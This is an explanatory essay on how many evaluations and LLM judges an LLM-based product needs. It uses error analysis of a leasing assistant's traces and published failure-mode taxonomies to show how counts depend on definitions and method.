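# How many evals an LLM product needs

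## The claim and what it counts

Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and agents, check those products with tests that practitioners loosely call "evals". Some evals are a few lines of code. Others use an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to return pass or fail on one kind of mistake. Someone has to build and maintain each eval, so it matters how many a product needs. Some people who teach the subject think a handful of judges is enough. In *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a September 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, the host Lenny Rachitsky asked Shreya Shankar how many judge prompts she usually ends up with. "For me, between four and seven," she said.

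Her reason was that many failures go away once the developers ask for something they had left out of the product's prompt (its standing written instructions). A judge is for what she called "the pesky ones", where the prompt already describes the right behaviour and the product still gets it wrong. Rachitsky asked about a common practice in ordinary software, writing a test for a bug after fixing it so that it can't return unnoticed. Shankar thought a team could do the same here if it likes, but that time and money are limited and should go to the areas that keep causing trouble.

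The range is one practitioner's recollection. Shankar named no products behind it, gave no dataset, and didn't say whether she was counting at launch or after a year of use. She works on applications herself, and she and the other guest, the machine learning engineer and consultant Hamel Husain, had by then taught more than 2,000 product managers and engineers, so her number is worth more than a guess. But her products aren't necessarily a representative sample, and both guests sell a course on the subject. It's hard to tell how this interest affects the number. A low figure makes the work look manageable (Rachitsky called it "very relieving"), but people who sell eval training gain little by telling customers that they need few evals.

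An online summary of the episode, also titled *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, describes four to seven judges as "sufficient" for "most products". This changes Shankar's "for me" to most products, and the number Shankar ends up with to the number that is enough. The second change matters more. A team can stop at five judges because only five failures survived its prompt fixes, or because it ran out of time with ten more on the list. Shankar's answer includes both reasons, but the count shows how many judges the product needed only in the first case.

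### One product, in the field's terms

Husain demonstrated the work on the podcast with logs from Nurture Boss, a company whose AI assistant deals with current and prospective tenants for property managers. The assistant communicates by chat, text message and voice, looks up apartments in a database, and books appointments through software tools.

A trace is the full record of an interaction, including the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and the data they returned. In one trace, a prospective tenant asks for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant queries the database and replies that it has several one-bedrooms but none listed with a study. The tenant asks to be notified when one becomes available. The assistant answers that it has no specific information on that, the tenant thanks it, and the conversation ends.

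Husain noted on this trace that the assistant should have handed the conversation to a human. Property managers pay for the product partly to handle leads, and it had just let one go. Nothing the assistant said was false, though, and Husain remarked that a lot of people would pass the trace. In other traces, the assistant offered a virtual tour that didn't exist, transferred a call without checking with the caller, and failed to follow the conversation when somebody split a sentence across several text messages.

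A failure mode is a named category of similar failures in one product, such as "doesn't hand over to a human when it should". Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong, grouping the notes into failure modes and counting them. *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) reports that the main failure modes in the leasing assistant involved conversation flow, handoffs and rescheduling.

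Nobody can read thousands of traces every week, so for some failure modes a team builds an evaluator, an automated check for whether one particular failure is present in an output or trace. If a plain rule is enough to identify the failure, the evaluator can be ordinary code, called a code-based check. For example, code can look up the calendar to check whether the assistant proposed a showing at an unavailable time. Deciding whether the assistant should have handed over to a human takes judgement, so Husain wrote a prompt for an LLM judge. The prompt lists the situations that call for a handoff (a person asks for a human and the assistant ignores the request, a resident raises something sensitive, someone wants a tour the same day) and asks for true or false. An LLM judge takes much more work than a code-based check, because a person must label examples by hand before anyone knows whether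 to trust it.

Teams typically rerun their evaluators on a stored collection of examples, called the eval set, whenever they change the product. Code-based checks and judges can use the same examples.

"Eval" also commonly refers to model benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. AI companies publish scores on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science reasoning. Product evaluation checks whether one specific product does what its makers want. Husain and Shankar write in their current FAQ, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, that a high benchmark score reveals little about whether an agent that cancels orders waits for the cancellation to go through before announcing it. No general benchmark includes a particular building's policy on virtual tours, either. Shankar's figure of four to seven refers to product evals, not benchmarks.

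### Four things to count

Even within product evaluation, "how many evals?" can mean how many failure modes, evaluators, judge prompts or examples. The figures in this table are invented to show how much the four counts can differ for a single product.

| Unit | One of them, in the leasing assistant | Invented count |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Doesn't hand over to a human when it should | 15 |
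| Evaluator | Any automated check for one failure, by code or by judge | 12 |
| Judge prompt | The instructions for the handoff judge | 5 |
| Example | One stored conversation in the eval set | 300 |

In one possible breakdown of the figures, fixes to the prompt and the software clear up six of the fifteen failure modes, so the team builds no evaluators for those. Eight of the remaining nine get one evaluator each: four judges and four code-based checks. The ninth, botched call transfers, gets one judge and three code-based checks, for a total of twelve evaluators, five of them judges. If every evaluator runs on every example, one run produces 3,600 verdicts, and someone could also report that as the number of evals.

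The four-way split of call transfers comes from a test in September 2026, when Husain tried Anthropic's new eval-building commands for Claude Code, its coding agent, on traces from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool produced a single call-transfer evaluator with four conditions, all of which a conversation had to meet to pass. The assistant had to ask for confirmation exactly once, say nothing between the caller's consent and the transfer, stay silent during and after the transfer, and never mention the mechanics aloud (for instance, by saying it was "triggering" a transfer). Husain thought the confirmation condition needed a judge and the other three needed only code. He would have preferred to keep the four separate, which would have made the same checks count as four evals instead of one.

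A single judge prompt can also combine several checks. Husain and Shankar write on hamel.dev that the most common mistake with judges is making one look for too many kinds of error, and they recommend a separate judge for each type of failure. Shankar's range presumably assumes judges that follow this advice. A team with two judges that each look for ten kinds of error has a lower count than hers, but it doesn't have less to check.

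The count of failure modes is even less exact, because it depends on how finely someone sorts the failures. Husain and Shankar advise keeping to under ten primary failure modes, so the invented assistant, with its fifteen, would be over their limit. The prompt that Lenny's Podcast published with the episode, for sorting notes with a language model, specifies five or six categories. Asking for so few is sensible if the aim is a list that people can act on, but the list is then short partly because someone asked for a short one. Merging two categories shortens the list without removing any failures from the product.

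Counts of examples are much higher. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise starting with 100 varied traces, and in the full FAQ they add that eval sets often grow to 100 examples or more. "About a hundred" and "about five" may therefore both be correct accounts of their advice, since only the first counts examples.

The limit recommended by DeepEval, an open-source evaluation tool, falls within Shankar's range of four to seven but does not support it, because the two sources disagree about which metrics to include. DeepEval's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends at most five metrics, so that teams have to prioritise: two or three generic ones for the type of system and one or two custom ones for the specific use. Most of DeepEval's metrics use an LLM as a judge, as Shankar's evaluators do, but Husain and Shankar reject generic metrics as measures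 of quality. Without those, DeepEval's advice comes down to one or two evaluators written for the product.

It also matters where an eval came from. In August 2026 the newsletter writer Peter Yang had Shankar and Husain audit his evals for an AI workflow that helps produce his podcast. Yang (2026) recounts in *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps* that they found strong "top-down" evals, which are rules he had set in advance, and almost no "bottom-up" ones, which start from failures in actual output. One rule was that every takeaway should be between 240 and 330 characters, which code can check. Another was that each takeaway should give plain, useful advice, which needs judgement. Anyone can write thirty such rules in an afternoon without reading a trace. Shankar's count of four to seven excludes them because, by her account, a judge is for a failure that someone has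 seen and failed to fix.

In the FAQ entry *What are AI Evals?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) write that most AI products need "several" evals because they can fail in different ways, and elsewhere in the FAQ they tell teams to expect "many evals, each checking a different failure". This is compatible with the podcast's "between four and seven" because the FAQ uses "evals" for every kind of check, including code, while Rachitsky had asked only about judge prompts. On hamel.dev, they also advise that a simple code assertion is probably worth having because it takes almost no effort, and that teams should save judges for failures that persist after prompt fixes. A team that follows this advice will tend to have many code checks and a few judges, so both statements will be true of it, as they are of the invented assistant with its twelve evaluators and five judges.

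This reading is plausible but not certain. Husain and Shankar last revised the entry in September 2026, a year after the podcast, and may have come to expect more evals by then. They also never give a number for "many." But shortening Shankar's answer to "you need four to seven evals" does seem to make it contradict her own FAQ.

### Three claims in one

Shankar's number rests on three separate claims, and any of them could be false while the other two hold.

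One claim is that a product has few failure modes that matter. Whether this is true depends on how "matter" is defined. Husain pointed out on Lenny's Podcast that the most frequent problem isn't necessarily the most important, since a rarer one may be very bad. But a team can make its list as short as it likes by raising the bar for what matters, so a fair test has to set the bar before anyone counts.

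Another claim is that prompt changes remove many of these failures. Husain's example was an output in the wrong format, perhaps because nobody had told the model which format to use. Such omissions surely happen, but neither guest offered counts of the same failure before and after a prompt change, which are needed to tell whether omissions account for a tenth of failures or most of them.

The remaining claim is that a few evaluators cover the rest. Coverage here means the share of the problems people notice that the evaluators also detect. Five evaluators might agree with a human expert on every example and still have poor coverage if tenants mostly complain about problems that none of the five checks for.

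Simple arithmetic connects the three claims to the number of judges. Assuming one judge for each failure mode that needs one:

judges = failure modes that matter × share that survive prompt fixes × share of the survivors that need a judge

For the invented assistant this is 15 × 9/15 × 5/9 = 5. If prompt fixes had removed nothing and the last share stayed the same, the assistant would need about eight judges, one more than the top of Shankar's range. If both shares stayed the same but the team had found 60 failure modes instead of 15, it would need 20, though that figure is rough because the shares would probably change as the list grew. The "four to seven" depends most on how many failure modes a product has, because that number has no upper limit and neither share can exceed one. It is also the number a team can most easily shrink by merging categories or reading too few traces.

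## Reading traces and counting failure modes

A team counts its product's failure modes through error analysis, and several of the analysts' decisions raise or lower the count. Husain and Shankar teach the method but didn't invent it. They call its two main steps "open coding" (writing notes) and "axial coding" (grouping the notes), terms that come from qualitative social science. On Lenny's Podcast, Husain showed an eight-year-old video of the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng teaching error analysis.

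### From traces to counts

A team starts by sampling about 100 traces. Husain and Shankar advise beginners to draw them at random, to get a feel for the product. Later, the team can look for problems in conversations that drew a complaint, ran unusually long or were slow. A team with no users yet can have a language model invent user messages, then run them through the product.

Under their current instructions, an AI agent clusters the logs and picks a varied sample. This should reveal more kinds of failure for the same amount of reading, but it distorts the counts. If phone calls make up a fifth of the sample but a fiftieth of the traffic, problems specific to phone calls will look ten times as common as they are. To estimate how common each failure is, a team also needs a random sample.

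The next step is open coding, in which someone who knows the business reads each trace, decides whether it passes, and writes a free-form note on what went wrong. The note should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and it should describe the problem without guessing at the cause. Kortix's *error analysis*, a set of instructions for AI agents that closely follows Husain and Shankar's method, gives "SQL missed the budget constraint" as an example of a good note. Its example of a bad note speculates about what the model understood. Reviewers also write down problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, if a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, they note the missing link even if the agent has no way to fetch one.

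In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (hamel.dev, 2025, revised September 2026), Husain and Shankar tell reviewers to annotate at least 30 traces by hand before looking at an agent's suggestions. They worry that the agent's early guesses can bias reviewers, who may then miss failures that depend on knowing the product. On the podcast, Shankar was willing to bet that ChatGPT would approve the conversation in which the leasing assistant offered a virtual tour, because it couldn't know that the building had none. That bet seems a good one, but in another recorded demonstration, *How to Master AI Evals*, ChatGPT did notice that the assistant had ignored a tenant's request about the bathroom. Models have improved since, so the reason to read traces by hand is now more that the agent hasn't been told everything about the product than that it reads poorly.

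After the first 30 traces, the agent searches the rest for likely instances of the failures already described, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that also updates the categories as the reviewer writes and rechecks earlier traces for each new pattern. This saves a lot of reading, but searching for known failures is a poor way to find unknown ones. A reviewer who reads only the agent's suggestions may see the list stop growing while the product still has undiscovered failures. The tool chooses the next traces based on the reviewer's earlier labels, which could reduce or worsen this problem depending on how strongly it favours unfamiliar traces.

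In axial coding, the reviewer groups the notes into categories, each with a specific name and a one-sentence definition. Kortix suggests starting after 30 to 50 traces, since early categories help the reviewer see what to look for in the rest. The reviewer then goes back through all the traces, marks each one pass or fail on every category, and counts the failures in each category. Two or three rounds of merging, splitting and relabelling usually follow.

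The reviewer stops at saturation, when new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change existing ones. Kortix puts that point at roughly 100 traces read, with nothing new in the last 20. Shankar said on the podcast that some people find they need 60 traces, or 40, or only 15. Husain said there that no number is magic, and that they recommend 100 mainly so that the task doesn't intimidate people. The FAQ on hamel.dev now recommends at least 100, and more for as long as the reviewer is still learning something. So 100 is a sensible rule of thumb, but nobody derived it from how rare the failures are.

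### The leasing assistant's count

Husain's notes on Nurture Boss, the leasing assistant, were short and informal, such as "Should have handed off to a human" and "offered virtual tour". For the garbled exchange, he wrote that text messaging had made the conversation flow "janky". Shankar warned against writing only "janky", because neither a model nor a person sorting the notes later could tell what it meant.

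In *How to Master AI Evals*, about 100 traces yielded around 40 errors. Husain exported the notes and had Claude, Anthropic's model, propose categories. Its suggestions included "capability limitations", "misrepresentation" and "process and protocol violations". Husain found several of them too broad to act on. He rewrote the list with more specific names:

- tour scheduling and rescheduling
- handoff or transfer to a human
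- formatting errors in the output
- conversational flow
- promises to follow up that the assistant didn't keep

A spreadsheet formula then used a language model to assign each note to one of these categories, and a pivot table counted the notes in each. Conversational flow accounted for 17 issues. If both recordings use the same notes, as the matching prompt and categories suggest, that is about two fifths of the errors. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) reports that conversation flow, handoffs and rescheduling together made up over 60% of all problems.

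This is good evidence that a few categories can account for most of the recorded problems in one product, and it showed the team what to work on first. It's much weaker evidence about how many evaluators the product needs. The remaining problems, somewhat under 40%, could fall into two categories or fifteen, and a team might want an evaluator for a rare category if its failures do enough damage.

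The counts also lack a denominator, the number of conversations in which each failure could have occurred. Some failures can only occur in particular situations, so a moderate count, such as seventeen issues in about 100 conversations, can hide a high failure rate in those situations. In the field guide's example, the assistant failed 66% of the time when people proposed a date with phrases such as "two weeks from now". Such a failure could be uncommon across all conversations and still affect most of the tenants who try to book a tour this way.

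*Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows* (Vo, 2025) gives a different list of failures for the same product: handoff failures, tour-scheduling failures, and failures to respond properly to a tenant's question. The list omits conversational flow, the assistant's most frequent problem. Vo's last category may include some of those 17 issues, or Vo may have chosen not to list them.

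### Three categories or eight

The table below shows how much the count of failure modes depends on how the reviewer defines the categories. The ten problems come from Husain's walkthroughs of the leasing assistant, with the wording shortened. Both sets of categories are invented for illustration.

| Problem noted | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't hand over when no apartment had a study | Handoffs and follow-up | Drops a request it can't meet |
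| Promised to check on bathrooms, then didn't | Handoffs and follow-up | Drops a request it can't meet |
| Transferred a call without asking | Handoffs and follow-up | Transfers without consent |
| Lost track of a sentence split over several texts | Conversation | Mishandles split messages |
| Guessed what "four month rent" meant | Conversation | Doesn't ask when a request is unclear |
| Ignored a stated wish about the bathroom | Conversation | Ignores a stated requirement |
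| Put web formatting in a text message | Conversation | Wrong format for the channel |
| Offered a virtual tour that didn't exist | Tours | Offers a service that doesn't exist |
| Booked a second tour instead of moving the first | Tours | Gets bookings wrong |
| Booked today when the tenant said tomorrow | Tours | Gets bookings wrong |

The short list has three categories and the longer one has eight, and both fit the notes. On the short list, "Conversation" is clearly the biggest problem, with four of the ten notes, while no category on the longer list has more than two. The share held by the top three categories drops from 100% to 50%. Husain's figure of over 60% could drop in the same way. He said he likes to break conversational flow into about three subcategories, and splitting its 17 issues three ways would leave an average of fewer than six in each.

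The longer list is the more realistic guide to the number of evaluators. A single judge for "Conversation" would have to check for split messages, unclear requests, ignored requirements and bad formatting at once, and Husain and Shankar warn against overloading a judge like this. The longer list puts bad formatting in its own category, which a few lines of code can check.

One way to decide how finely to divide the notes is to split those that look alike but have different root causes. Kortix, for example, separates an assistant that invents solar panels for a property from one that invents a tour the client never requested. The last two problems in the table probably have different causes too (a missing rescheduling function and a prompt without the current date), so this rule would turn eight categories into nine. The rule is sensible but awkward to apply at this stage, because Husain and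 Shankar tell reviewers not to look into causes while writing notes. The list will have to change again once engineers find the causes.

A prompt can fix the number of failure categories before anyone looks at the notes. Husain also used the Lenny's Podcast grouping prompt, which asks for five or six categories, in *How to Master AI Evals*, and his edited list had five. Kortix's version of the prompt asks for 5 to 10. skills.sh's *analyze trace failures*, also written for agents, requires 4 to 8 failure modes before the job is done. Running the same notes again with the number removed, or set to fifteen, would show whether the prompt determines the count. Neither of Husain's recordings includes this check, so it's impossible to say how many categories Claude would have proposed on its own.

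This is uncomfortably close to Shankar's four to seven judges. A team that starts with six categories and builds at most one judge for each can't end up with more than six, however varied its failures are. That doesn't explain Shankar's own figure, since she may well group her notes differently. But if other teams use the published prompt and report that they also needed about five judges, their reports would be weak evidence for her figure.

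Shankar's partial remedy is to add a "none of the above" option when a model assigns notes to categories. Any note that lands there is a sign that the list of categories is incomplete. Husain said in *How to Master AI Evals* that he should have included this option in his spreadsheet. Without it, the model has to put every odd note into the nearest category, which hides failure modes that nobody named in advance.

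### One failure per trace, or all of them

On Lenny's Podcast, Husain advised reviewers to write down only the first thing they see go wrong in a trace, "the most upstream error", and move on. The FAQ still recommends this for beginners, though it allows them to tag every independent failure if they have time.

Recording only the first failure in a trace is faster, and it also avoids counting the later errors that the first one causes. When a tenant wrote "What's up to four month rent?", the assistant took it as a question about rent specials, and that misunderstanding affected the rest of the conversation. A reviewer who noted every bad reply would record several failures that might not have happened if the assistant had asked what the tenant meant.

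Recording only the first failure in a trace misses later failures that are unrelated to it. In one trace from *How to Master AI Evals*, the assistant scheduled a virtual tour that the building didn't offer. When the tenant asked to change the date, it booked a second tour without canceling the first. Husain noted both problems. If he had stopped at the first, he would have missed the double booking, which wouldn't have been fixed by making the assistant offer only the tours available.

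Suppose formatting slips occur in 10 of 100 conversations, and a different failure occurs earlier in 40 of the 100. If the two are independent, about 4 of the 10 slips come after another failure, so a reviewer who stops at the first problem in each conversation records about 6 slips instead of 10. The undercount is larger for failures that tend to come late in a conversation, such as botched handoffs and forgotten promises. Some of these may never be the first failure in any trace, in which case the reviewer misses them entirely.

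Going back to label every trace on every category partly fixes this. If "wrong format for the channel" is on the list, the reviewer will find the 4 missing slips. But relabelling can only recover failures that already have a category. To find the others, the team has to fix the early failures, collect new traces and read again. Husain and Shankar tell teams to repeat error analysis often, so the rule is a reasonable way to start, but a bad basis for announcing a final count after one pass.

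### Who decides, and when they change their mind

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend that one domain expert, whom they call the "benevolent dictator", do the coding. That might be a lawyer for a legal product or a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, and it's often the product manager. Committees make the work slow and expensive. Larger organisations may need several reviewers, who should then measure how often they agree. A single reviewer leaves no disagreements to resolve, but the team never learns how much a second expert's list of failure modes would have differed.

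A small study gives some idea of how far competent people can differ. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automated checks for a simple task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, had to extract up to three well-known people or things, excluding hashtags, from each of 100 tweets. The participants, recruited through a Twitter post, had all built LLM pipelines before. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and selected the checks that best matched those grades. Each had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

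Every participant had a criterion about hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted it extracted without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the hash sign and matched only the second participant's grades. An output listing "Nike" would fail if the first participant were the benevolent dictator and pass if the second were.

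The study's main finding was that a person's judgement changes as they grade. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs is also how they work out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and saw two forms of it. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by failing any output in which some extracted item wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of the items were proper nouns. Under the looser rule, fewer outputs count as failures even though the product hasn't changed.

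Grading before choosing any criteria helped, but didn't prevent drift. One of the two participants who graded first discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who hadn't graded first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. One person also resisted drift, twice giving an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which made those labels wrong.

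It's less clear whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt it because their participants were adapting to the particular outputs they saw, so new outputs should bring new adjustments. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep testing what a standard means. The argument is plausible, but 40-minute sessions can't show what happens after a week. Only three of the nine participants revised their criteria in a second round. The study was also small, its participants were all experienced developers, and it didn't cover products in use.

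Later work is consistent with the finding but doesn't settle that question. Husain's field guide reports that Phillip Carter, who worked on a query-writing assistant at the software company Honeycomb, noticed while reviewing outputs that he had judged some edge cases inconsistently. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed domain experts as they reviewed a rubric for a chatbot. Their criteria became more descriptive as they did so, and comparing the chatbot's outputs with an LLM judge's scores revealed disagreements between the experts and the judge. The study extends the observation from developers in a short session to domain experts on a real project.

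*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compared two waves of human ratings of research ideas over a longer interval, using a set of control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved. Research ideas are very different from leasing conversations, but the same concern applies. A system tuned to earlier ratings may look better or worse only because the raters' standards have changed. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool designed on the assumption that people discover their criteria by looking at outputs. Because the paper takes criteria drift as its starting point, it shows that other researchers find the idea useful but adds little independent evidence that drift occurs.

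In error analysis, a reviewer shouldn't write a detailed rubric before reading the traces. Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A checklist based on the policy would pass every one of these conversations, and the reviewer might realise only after reading a few that the process is maddening for customers.

Drift also makes saturation harder to reach, because the rule requires existing failure modes to stop changing as well as new ones to stop appearing. If a reviewer decides at trace 60 that a missed handoff includes any request the assistant can't fulfil, the first 59 traces have to be reviewed again under the new definition, or the count of missed handoffs will mix two definitions.

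## How many failure modes published studies find

Several research groups have done error analysis on a larger scale than most product teams could manage, and most of their lists contain 10 to 20 failure modes. Husain's list for the leasing assistant had five. The researchers studied different systems and grouped failures by different rules, so their longer lists don't mean that Husain missed anything.

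*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which several LLM agents share a task. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the wrong answers of 83 models on 35 datasets. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates error analysis and compares the results with lists that human experts had made for three agent benchmarks: ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), GAIA (questions that require web research) and WebShop (online shopping).

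| System | Material | Who grouped the failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent systems (Cemri and colleagues) | Over 150 traces | Human experts | 14 |
| 83 models on 35 datasets (Ashury-Tahan and colleagues) | 7,049 wrong answers | A language model | 17 |
| ALFWorld agents | 100 failed traces | Human experts | 15 |
| GAIA agents | 50 failed traces | Human experts | 11 |
| WebShop agents | 50 failed traces | Human experts | 10 |
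| Leasing assistant (Husain) | About 100 traces, 40 errors | Husain, with Claude's suggestions | 5 |

The trace numbers for ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop come from Lu and colleagues' list of datasets. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the experts coded about 500 traces per benchmark, so the failure modes for these three benchmarks may come from many more traces than the table shows. The leasing assistant is the only deployed product in the table.

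### Fourteen modes in multi-agent systems

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 30 traces from each of five systems. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, write software by having agents play roles in a software company. Annotators read traces until they stopped finding new kinds of failure, which took each annotator over 20 hours, and then grouped their notes into a first version of a failure taxonomy called MAST.

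Three annotators tested this version by separately labelling the same five traces. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They redefined, split, merged, added and deleted modes until they agreed on all five traces. On five new traces their kappa was 0.92, and on another five it was 0.84. The final definitions are therefore clear enough for different people to apply consistently. But high agreement doesn't mean 14 is the right number, because three other people could have agreed on an equally clear list of 10 or 20.

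In the April 2025 version of the paper, the five most common modes account for 64% of failures: repeating a step, acting against the agent's own stated reasoning, failing to ask for clarification, disobeying the task specification, and not recognising when to stop. The rarest mode, ignoring another agent's input, accounts for 0.17%. *Maat* (2026), a paper on controlling multi-agent workflows, reports that the percentages differ between revisions, so these may be out of date.

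The largest of MAST's three groups, "specification issues", accounts for 42% of the failures. A clearer prompt could remove only some of these, because the group includes repeated steps and lost conversation history, which often have causes other than an unclear prompt.

The number of modes has stayed the same as the dataset has grown. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes MAST as covering 1,642 traces from seven systems, still with 14 modes. This is only weak evidence of saturation, because a language model labelled the traces, and Cemri and colleagues' labelling prompt gives it the existing modes to choose from, so it won't find new ones.

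Cemri and colleagues also deliberately limited MAST to failures of correctness and completion, so it has no mode for inefficiency. In one trace, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, although a single request would have fetched them all. A company that pays for each round would probably want to count this as a failure.

MAST's list also doesn't fully fit other designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy of failures for agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes don't arise in that setting, including step repetition, which was the most common one in April 2025. Other failures arise only when agents have separate owners or private information, so MAST has no equivalent for them. A team that copied MAST's list could check for failures its product can't have and miss some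 that it does have.

### Seventeen categories of wrong answer

For ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compared each wrong answer with a reference answer or other models' correct answers, where these existed, and labeled only the first major error, a shortcut Husain also recommends to beginners. It then proposed categories from the first batch of short labels, revised them with each later batch, and assigned every label to a category.

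The prompt's limit of 25 categories doesn't explain why the model stopped at 17. Those 17 are only the top layer, and the procedure could divide each one further, for up to three layers in total. "Missing required element", the most common category at 16% of failures, contains "missing contextual details", which in turn contains "background context omission". Counting the lower layers would give a far longer list from the same 7,049 failures.

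When run on a single dataset, MMLU-Pro, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method found only five categories. The earlier MMLU-Pro paper also reports five, counting "other", from sorting GPT-4o's errors by hand. A product is more like one dataset than like 35, so this is some reason to expect a shorter list from a narrow product. But a multiple-choice question offers fewer ways to fail than a conversation in which the assistant also has to book appointments and transfer calls.

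Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested how much their 17 categories depended on the setup. With a larger sample and a reworded prompt, they recovered 88% of the original categories. With a smaller sample and a smaller model, they recovered only 52%, though these included eight of the ten most common. So the common categories are fairly dependable, but the rare ones depend on the sample size and the model used.

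Some of the variation arises before the errors are grouped. The researchers also reworded the prompt that labels individual errors and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. In a quarter of cases, the two labels described different errors. The rest differed mainly in how specific they were.

Both studies also tested models that are now old. The multi-agent systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the models in ErrorAtlas include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. A product built on a current model would probably have almost no failures in categories such as "unit conversion error". But people now give models longer and harder tasks, which may have led to new kinds of failure, so it's hard to tell whether a new count would be lower.

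### Automating the whole procedure

Lu and colleagues' program, AutoTraceGT, repeats the steps that Husain and Shankar teach, with language models doing all the reading and grouping.

1. The program draws 30 traces at random from those it hasn't used.
2. A coding agent reads each trace and labels stretches of behaviour, with a quotation as evidence. "Repeat failed approach" is a typical label.
3. A grouping agent sorts the labels from the batch into categories.
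4. A codebook manager compares each new category with the running list. It can add the category, merge it into an existing one, split one, or flag a problem. Its instructions tell it to merge whenever a compatible category exists.
5. The program stops when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's decisions in two batches running. Otherwise it draws another 30 traces.

One category shows how much merging affects the length of the list. In a run on traces from SWE-agent, a program that tries to fix bugs in software projects, the manager created "edit application errors" with nine supporting examples. Over the next nine versions of the list, it merged ten proposed categories into this one, including "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", by which point the category had 84 examples. Editing the wrong file and breaking the syntax of the right one are different mistakes, and a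 manager that kept them separate would have produced a longer list.

AutoTraceGT can stop while it's still adding categories, as long as it adds them slowly, whereas Kortix's stopping rule requires 20 traces in a row with nothing new. Most AutoTraceGT runs stopped well below the threshold. In 12 runs on SWE-agent traces, the median share of additions in the last batch was 5.6%, and the highest was 16.7%. Lowering the threshold to 10% made one of the models, GPT-4.1-mini, read an average of seven more batches, or 210 traces.

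Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's lists with the human experts' lists for the three benchmarks. They also tried a one-pass method, in which the same model, GPT-5-mini, read as many traces as it could process at once and produced a list.

| Benchmark | Human list | AutoTraceGT list | Human modes it recovered | One-pass list | Human modes it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 10 | 60.0% |
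| GAIA | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 12 | 54.5% |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 10 | 63.6% |

AutoTraceGT's lists are longer than the human ones but still miss up to a quarter of the human modes. None of its three recovery percentages corresponds to a whole number of modes out of 15, 11 or 10, so Lu and colleagues must have calculated them from slightly different lists or averaged them. They also used GPT-5 to match the categories. When two graduate students checked 100 of these matching decisions, they found more missed matches than false ones, so the true recovery rate may be somewhat higher.

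The students also reviewed the 17 AutoTraceGT categories that matched nothing on the human lists. They considered all 17 to be real patterns and agreed that 14 were failures. In one, an agent announces a change of plan and then carries on as before. In another, a shopping agent keeps switching between turning pages and starting over, which the human list had filed under "inefficient plan". So the experts missed some failures and grouped others more broadly, which made their lists shorter.

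The one-pass lists had 10 to 12 categories and missed between 36% and 45% of the failure modes that human experts found. That should worry a team that pastes its traces into a chatbot and asks for a list of problems. Husain avoided part of this problem by writing his own notes before he asked Claude to group them.

### Eleven, twenty or twenty-six

Lu and colleagues also tried different setups on traces from the same source. With GPT-5-mini, the program found 20 categories in SWE-agent traces. To see whether the preference for merging was keeping the number low, they reran the later stages with a prompt that treated adding and merging equally, and the list grew to 26. They had also turned off early stopping, so some of the extra six may have come from reading further. When they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead of GPT-5-mini, the median list had 11 categories.

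The lists of 20 and 26 seem to describe much the same behaviour. Lu and colleagues measured their similarity at 0.957, compared with 0.923 for repeat runs of one setup on different traces and 0.791 for unrelated lists. But the measure compares the average meaning of the categories, so splitting one category into two similar ones barely changes the score. It is therefore a good test of whether two lists cover the same behaviour, but not of how finely each list divides it, which also matters when deciding how many evaluators to build.

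Small changes in wording had less effect on the number of categories. On ALFWorld, three versions of the labelling prompt, each run with the traces in two orders, produced between 16 and 20 categories.

The SWE-agent numbers also overstate the number of failure modes, because AutoTraceGT analysed successful traces as well as failed ones and listed any recurring behaviour. One pattern it found, building a small test that reproduces a bug before fixing it, was associated with success, so a team wouldn't need an evaluator to catch it.

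### How quickly new modes appear

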